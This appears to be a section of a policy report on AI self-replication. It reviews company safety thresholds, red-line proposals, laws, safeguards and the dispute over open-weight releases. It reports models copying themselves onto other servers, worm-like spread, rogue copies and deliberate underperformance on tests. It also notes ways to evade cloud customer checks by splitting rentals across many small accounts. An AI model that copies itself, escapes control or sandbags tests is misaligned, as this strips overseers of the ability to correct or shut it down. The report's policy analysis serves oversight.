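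This concern depends partly on how many copies can be made. The bank's system, which can handle only 400 calls, weakens the bargaining position of the people who answer the bank's phones, but if copies can be added on demand, they weaken the position of everyone whose work they can do, including people who keep their jobs. Limits on copying could therefore protect workers' bargaining power even if they didn't save any particular job.

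A job guarantee would not restore that power, because a government could withdraw it from people whose work it no longer needed. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense, but a later government could repeal the tax. By then, citizens would have to defend it mainly with their votes, because a strike would no longer do the government much harm.

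## Rules and safeguards against uncontrolled copying

Most rules that mention AI replication are ones that AI companies wrote for themselves. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published such a policy. The policies typically set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The company promises that if a model reaches one, it will strengthen safeguards before releasing the model or, in the most serious cases, before developing it further.

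In 2024, autonomous replication was a common capability threshold, along with help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a threshold that covered replication, but it seems that none of them did by late 2026.

### How three companies dropped their thresholds

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made autonomous replication a trigger for ASL-3, a set of stricter safeguards. According to Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*, Anthropic reduced the trigger to a "checkpoint" in late 2024, so the ability to replicate no longer led automatically to stricter safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, reportedly dropped the checkpoint.

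Anthropic's early warning test measured replication ability indirectly, using five tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. A model reached the warning line if it passed at least half of them, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. This was cautious, since a model that succeeds at a task only 7 percent of the time has an even chance of passing it. But a commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out that these weren't the tasks that defined the replication threshold, so the test may have been a poor warning of it.

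*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticises version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024. According to the post, this version doesn't mention self-exfiltration, apart from a note in parentheses that replication may warrant attention. It covered only security against theft, whereas the first policy had aimed at containment, which covers both a thief who steals the weights and a model that copies them out itself.

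Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy, from version 1.0 to version 3.3 of May 2026. The log describes several changes to thresholds but never mentions replication. A week after Zhou and Freeman's warning in October 2026, Anthropic updated its separate list of safety goals. That update concerned tests of its safeguards against biological weapons (Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*).

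OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split up Model Autonomy, the category that used to cover replication. Self-improvement became a tracked category, with thresholds that require safeguards. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a research category, which OpenAI studies but has set no threshold at which it must act. The only response the framework lists for replication is to make it a tracked category.

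OpenAI's definition of replication is also narrow. The model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It excludes anything the model does with abilities from a tracked category, so a worm that breaks into computers would come under cybersecurity. A model that rented servers with money from online fraud would come under replication, which has no threshold.

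If a model reaches "Critical", the highest level in the cybersecurity category, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, several experts told Fortune that OpenAI's models appeared to have reached that level (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began another revision of the framework (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

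Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had the most explicit threshold, which was based on a model's ability to run copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind was concerned that a model with this ability could scale up harmful activity without running short of resources. Version 3.1, from April 2026, has no such threshold. Google instead looks for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that it "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This covers some of the same danger, but it could miss a model that is good at copying itself but bad at deceiving its overseers.

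### The companies' reasons and the critics' case

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025, it said its account of how replication would cause severe harm wasn't mature enough. That was reasonable at the time, but experiments in 2026 have made replication much easier to measure. Severity is now more doubtful than measurability, because no botnet has come close to causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

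Anthropic's (2026) stated reasons for version 3.0 are more general: to reinforce what had worked, improve what hadn't, and make its decisions more transparent. The new version requires Anthropic to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a long section on misaligned models, which includes weight security and sandboxing among the controls that can block them. Anthropic can therefore still consider replication, but a model's success in a replication test no longer triggers anything automatically.

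Live in the Future argues that the companies relaxed their rules as models got better at replicating, and blames commercial incentives. But both companies changed their rules before the rise it measures, from 6 to 81 percent between May 2025 and May 2026. Anthropic weakened its trigger in late 2024, and OpenAI moved replication to its research category in April 2025. Models were still bad at replicating then, which fits OpenAI's explanation at least as well. The stronger criticism is that neither company appears to have restored a threshold now that models can replicate.

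A company could reply that copying does no harm by itself, and that thresholds for hacking and other dangerous skills would catch any replicator worth worrying about. This argument is persuasive for the most capable models, but less so for a small model that is only moderately good at hacking and spreads to machines whose owners never check them.

Critics also doubt that these policies commit the companies to much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version as better organised than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's latest version, describes it as improved overall but still dependent on the company's own judgement.

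METR has broadened its focus from autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) to rogue deployments, including those inside AI companies. A threshold for replication onto rented hardware would not cover unauthorised copies on a developer's own servers.

### Whether a red line could be defined and verified

A red line would ban replication outright rather than require safeguards for it. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed ruling out any AI system that can replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree to the step and help with it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and suggests a ban on autonomous replication as one of them. Governments have not reached such an agreement, with less than a month left before the deadline.

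Taken literally, the Beijing proposal forbids models from being able to copy themselves. Some open-weight models already can, and nobody can recall them, so a ban could apply only to new models. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a model that fails a replication test with one harness may pass with a better one, and some models might deliberately do badly in tests.

Forbidding the act of self-copying makes more sense, but agents copy themselves with permission every day. An owner who lets an agent start sub-agents or add servers doesn't approve each copy. A workable rule could require the owner to decide in advance how many copies may run, where, and for how long. Suppose a company allows an agent 50 copies on its own cluster for a week. A 51st copy would break the limits, as would a copy on someone else's server or one still running on the eighth day.

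Inspectors could check compliance with this rule in a data centre by comparing the owner's permissions with records of what ran on each chip. They couldn't do the same for millions of televisions and laptops. Compliance would therefore be fairly easy to verify for a trillion-parameter model, which would typically run in a data centre, but nearly impossible for a 4 GB model, which can run on a laptop.

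OpenAI has proposed a different kind of limit, aimed at the most capable systems. In September 2026, it said developers should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. On 30 November, it called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that developers would first have to show they can monitor their models well enough. A small model on a television box would fall far below these limits but might still be able to spread.

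### What the laws cover

The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to manage the risk of losing control of a model. Self-replication is one way that could happen, but the laws don't ban it.

The EU's code of practice, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and includes self-replication among the possible causes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy the code and California's law, uses the same definition. But its list of causes, which includes misalignment, deception and self-improvement, omits self-replication. The closest example, in the highest of its three risk tiers, is a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI describes most of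 these tiers as exploratory.

One of the AI Act's recitals, the introductory passages that explain the law's purpose, mentions models that make copies of themselves as a possible systemic risk. Live in the Future claims that the Act doesn't specifically address self-replication, but this is true only of its binding articles.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These risks include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" in an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage. Developers must also report a loss of control that causes death or injury. If a model copied itself onto a stranger's server and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it, unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

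New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes duties similar to California's but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days. China's 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework mentions the risk that AI could acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power, but it is non-binding guidance.

The California and EU rules could miss the models that spread most easily. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 pose systemic risk. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a 27-billion-parameter model trained on 40 trillion tokens would need 6 × (2.7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13), or about 6.5 × 10^24 operations. That is below both thresholds, yet Qwen3.6-27B, a model of this size, copied itself between four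 countries in Palisade's test. Training compute is a reasonable guide to a model's capability, but smaller models can run on many more machines.

The US government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the accord includes internal controls to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems. But the companies state only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt such controls. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly and set standards.

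### Which measures block which routes

An AI system can spread in several ways, and no single safeguard blocks all of them.

| Measure | Route it blocks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the weights | A closed model, or a thief, copies the weights out | Open-weight models, and copies inside the company |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Copies rent chips | Stolen computing power, and people who rent on an AI's behalf |
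| Limits on permissions and spending | An agent copies itself using its owner's accounts | Owners who remove the limits |
| Identifiers for agents | Copies pose as ordinary customers | Services that don't ask for an identifier |
| Bans on default passwords | A worm logs in to cheap devices | Older devices, and those that need no login |
| Quarantine by internet providers | Copies keep running on home devices | Infections the provider doesn't detect |

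Companies protect closed weights mainly by restricting access. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to require more than one person to approve access, grant it only temporarily, and plant fake weights to expose intruders. OpenAI's governance framework lists encryption, monitoring and approval by several people. Google recommends tighter security for models that can speed up or automate AI research, partly because the same measures help stop a model from exfiltrating itself.

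Limiting a server's outgoing bandwidth can also slow the copying of large models. At one megabit per second, a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would take about 185 days to transfer out. The same connection could still send users roughly 30,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token. The limit would be much less useful for a 4 GB model, which could be transferred in about nine hours.

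None of this stops a model from starting unauthorised copies on its developer's machines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what the company changed after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It has teams of its strongest models try to escape so that it can find weaknesses first, and it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

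#### Rented chips and owners' accounts

Cloud providers could verify their customers' identities, as banks do. If they checked only customers who rented more than 1,000 GPUs, copies of an AI could avoid the checks by renting 1,000 GPUs through 125 accounts of eight each. The checks would therefore need to cover small customers too, and link each account to a real person or company. This would cost providers money and reduce ordinary users' privacy, and a person could still rent chips for an AI. But investigators who found a rogue copy would have someone to contact.

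For agents with legitimate owners, limits on permissions are probably the easiest safeguard to apply. Live in the Future recommends requiring human approval before an agent starts new processes, transfers files or opens network connections. That would prevent many accidents, but approving each sub-agent is impractical when a job needs a thousand of them. A spending limit suits large jobs better. If each copy costs 10 dollars a day to run, a limit of 200 dollars a day allows no more than 20 copies, however the agent starts them. The limit works only if all the copies draw on the same account.

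An identifier would link an agent to the person or company responsible for it. A website that noticed an agent misbehaving could then alert the owner or ask the hosting company to stop it. A rogue agent wouldn't identify itself voluntarily, so the system would work only if enough services refused agents without an identifier. The system would also have to deal with agents that pose as people, which proof of personhood is meant to prevent.

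#### Home devices

Anthropic's suggestions for cheap devices are mostly old. Engadget reports that they include rules like the UK's PSTI Act, which bans easily guessable default passwords on connected products. Such rules make new devices harder to infect, but they do little for devices already in people's homes. A password rule alone wouldn't have stopped the worm in Zhou and Freeman's eight-node test, because the worm used an entry point that needed no login. Manufacturers would have to close such entry points as well.

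Anthropic also suggests that internet providers quarantine infected devices, a method that cleaned up most of the Mirai infections it was used on. Governments could require or pay providers to do this. It would work even if nobody knew which model had infected a device or who had released the model.

### The dispute over open-weight releases

An open-weight release gets around several safeguards at once, and the developer can't undo the release. Chris Canal told Engadget that there are many ideas for stopping an open-weight model from acting as a worm, "but there's nothing robust so far". In the main replication experiments, the agents installed weights only from open models.

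Supporters of open release can cite the same experiments, which researchers at Palisade and the University of Toronto could run without a leading developer's permission because they had open weights. Security teams can also run these models on their own machines and adapt them for defence. If only a few companies controlled all the capable models, they would have a great deal of power over everyone else, which is itself a danger.

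Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, the extra danger that one more release adds. If an equally capable open model already exists, releasing another may add little risk. Google takes this into account, and its framework allows an open release if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor.

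The argument from marginal risk is sound for a single release but can understate the risk of a series. If each new open model is 5 percent more capable than the best one before it, each release seems to add little risk, but after ten releases the best open model is 63 percent more capable. Judging each release against a fixed standard, such as whether the model can complete a replication test, would avoid this problem.

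Restricting open releases would also achieve little if only one country did it. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and small models are affordable to train. An H100 chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 4.5 million hours to train the 27-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. At the $1.90 an hour that Patel cites, renting the chips would cost about $9 million, not counting staff and failed attempts. Many companies and universities could raise that much. According to Business Today, OpenAI wants international discussions on standards to cover both open and closed models.

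Developers have the strongest reason to hold back small models that replicate well, because so many machines can run them. Before releasing one, a developer could remove its safety training, give it the best available harness and test whether it can spread through a closed network. If it can, the developer could offer it only through an API while device makers and network owners fix the weaknesses it exploited. Users would lose some freedom and convenience during a wait of a few months, but the developer could still release the weights afterward.
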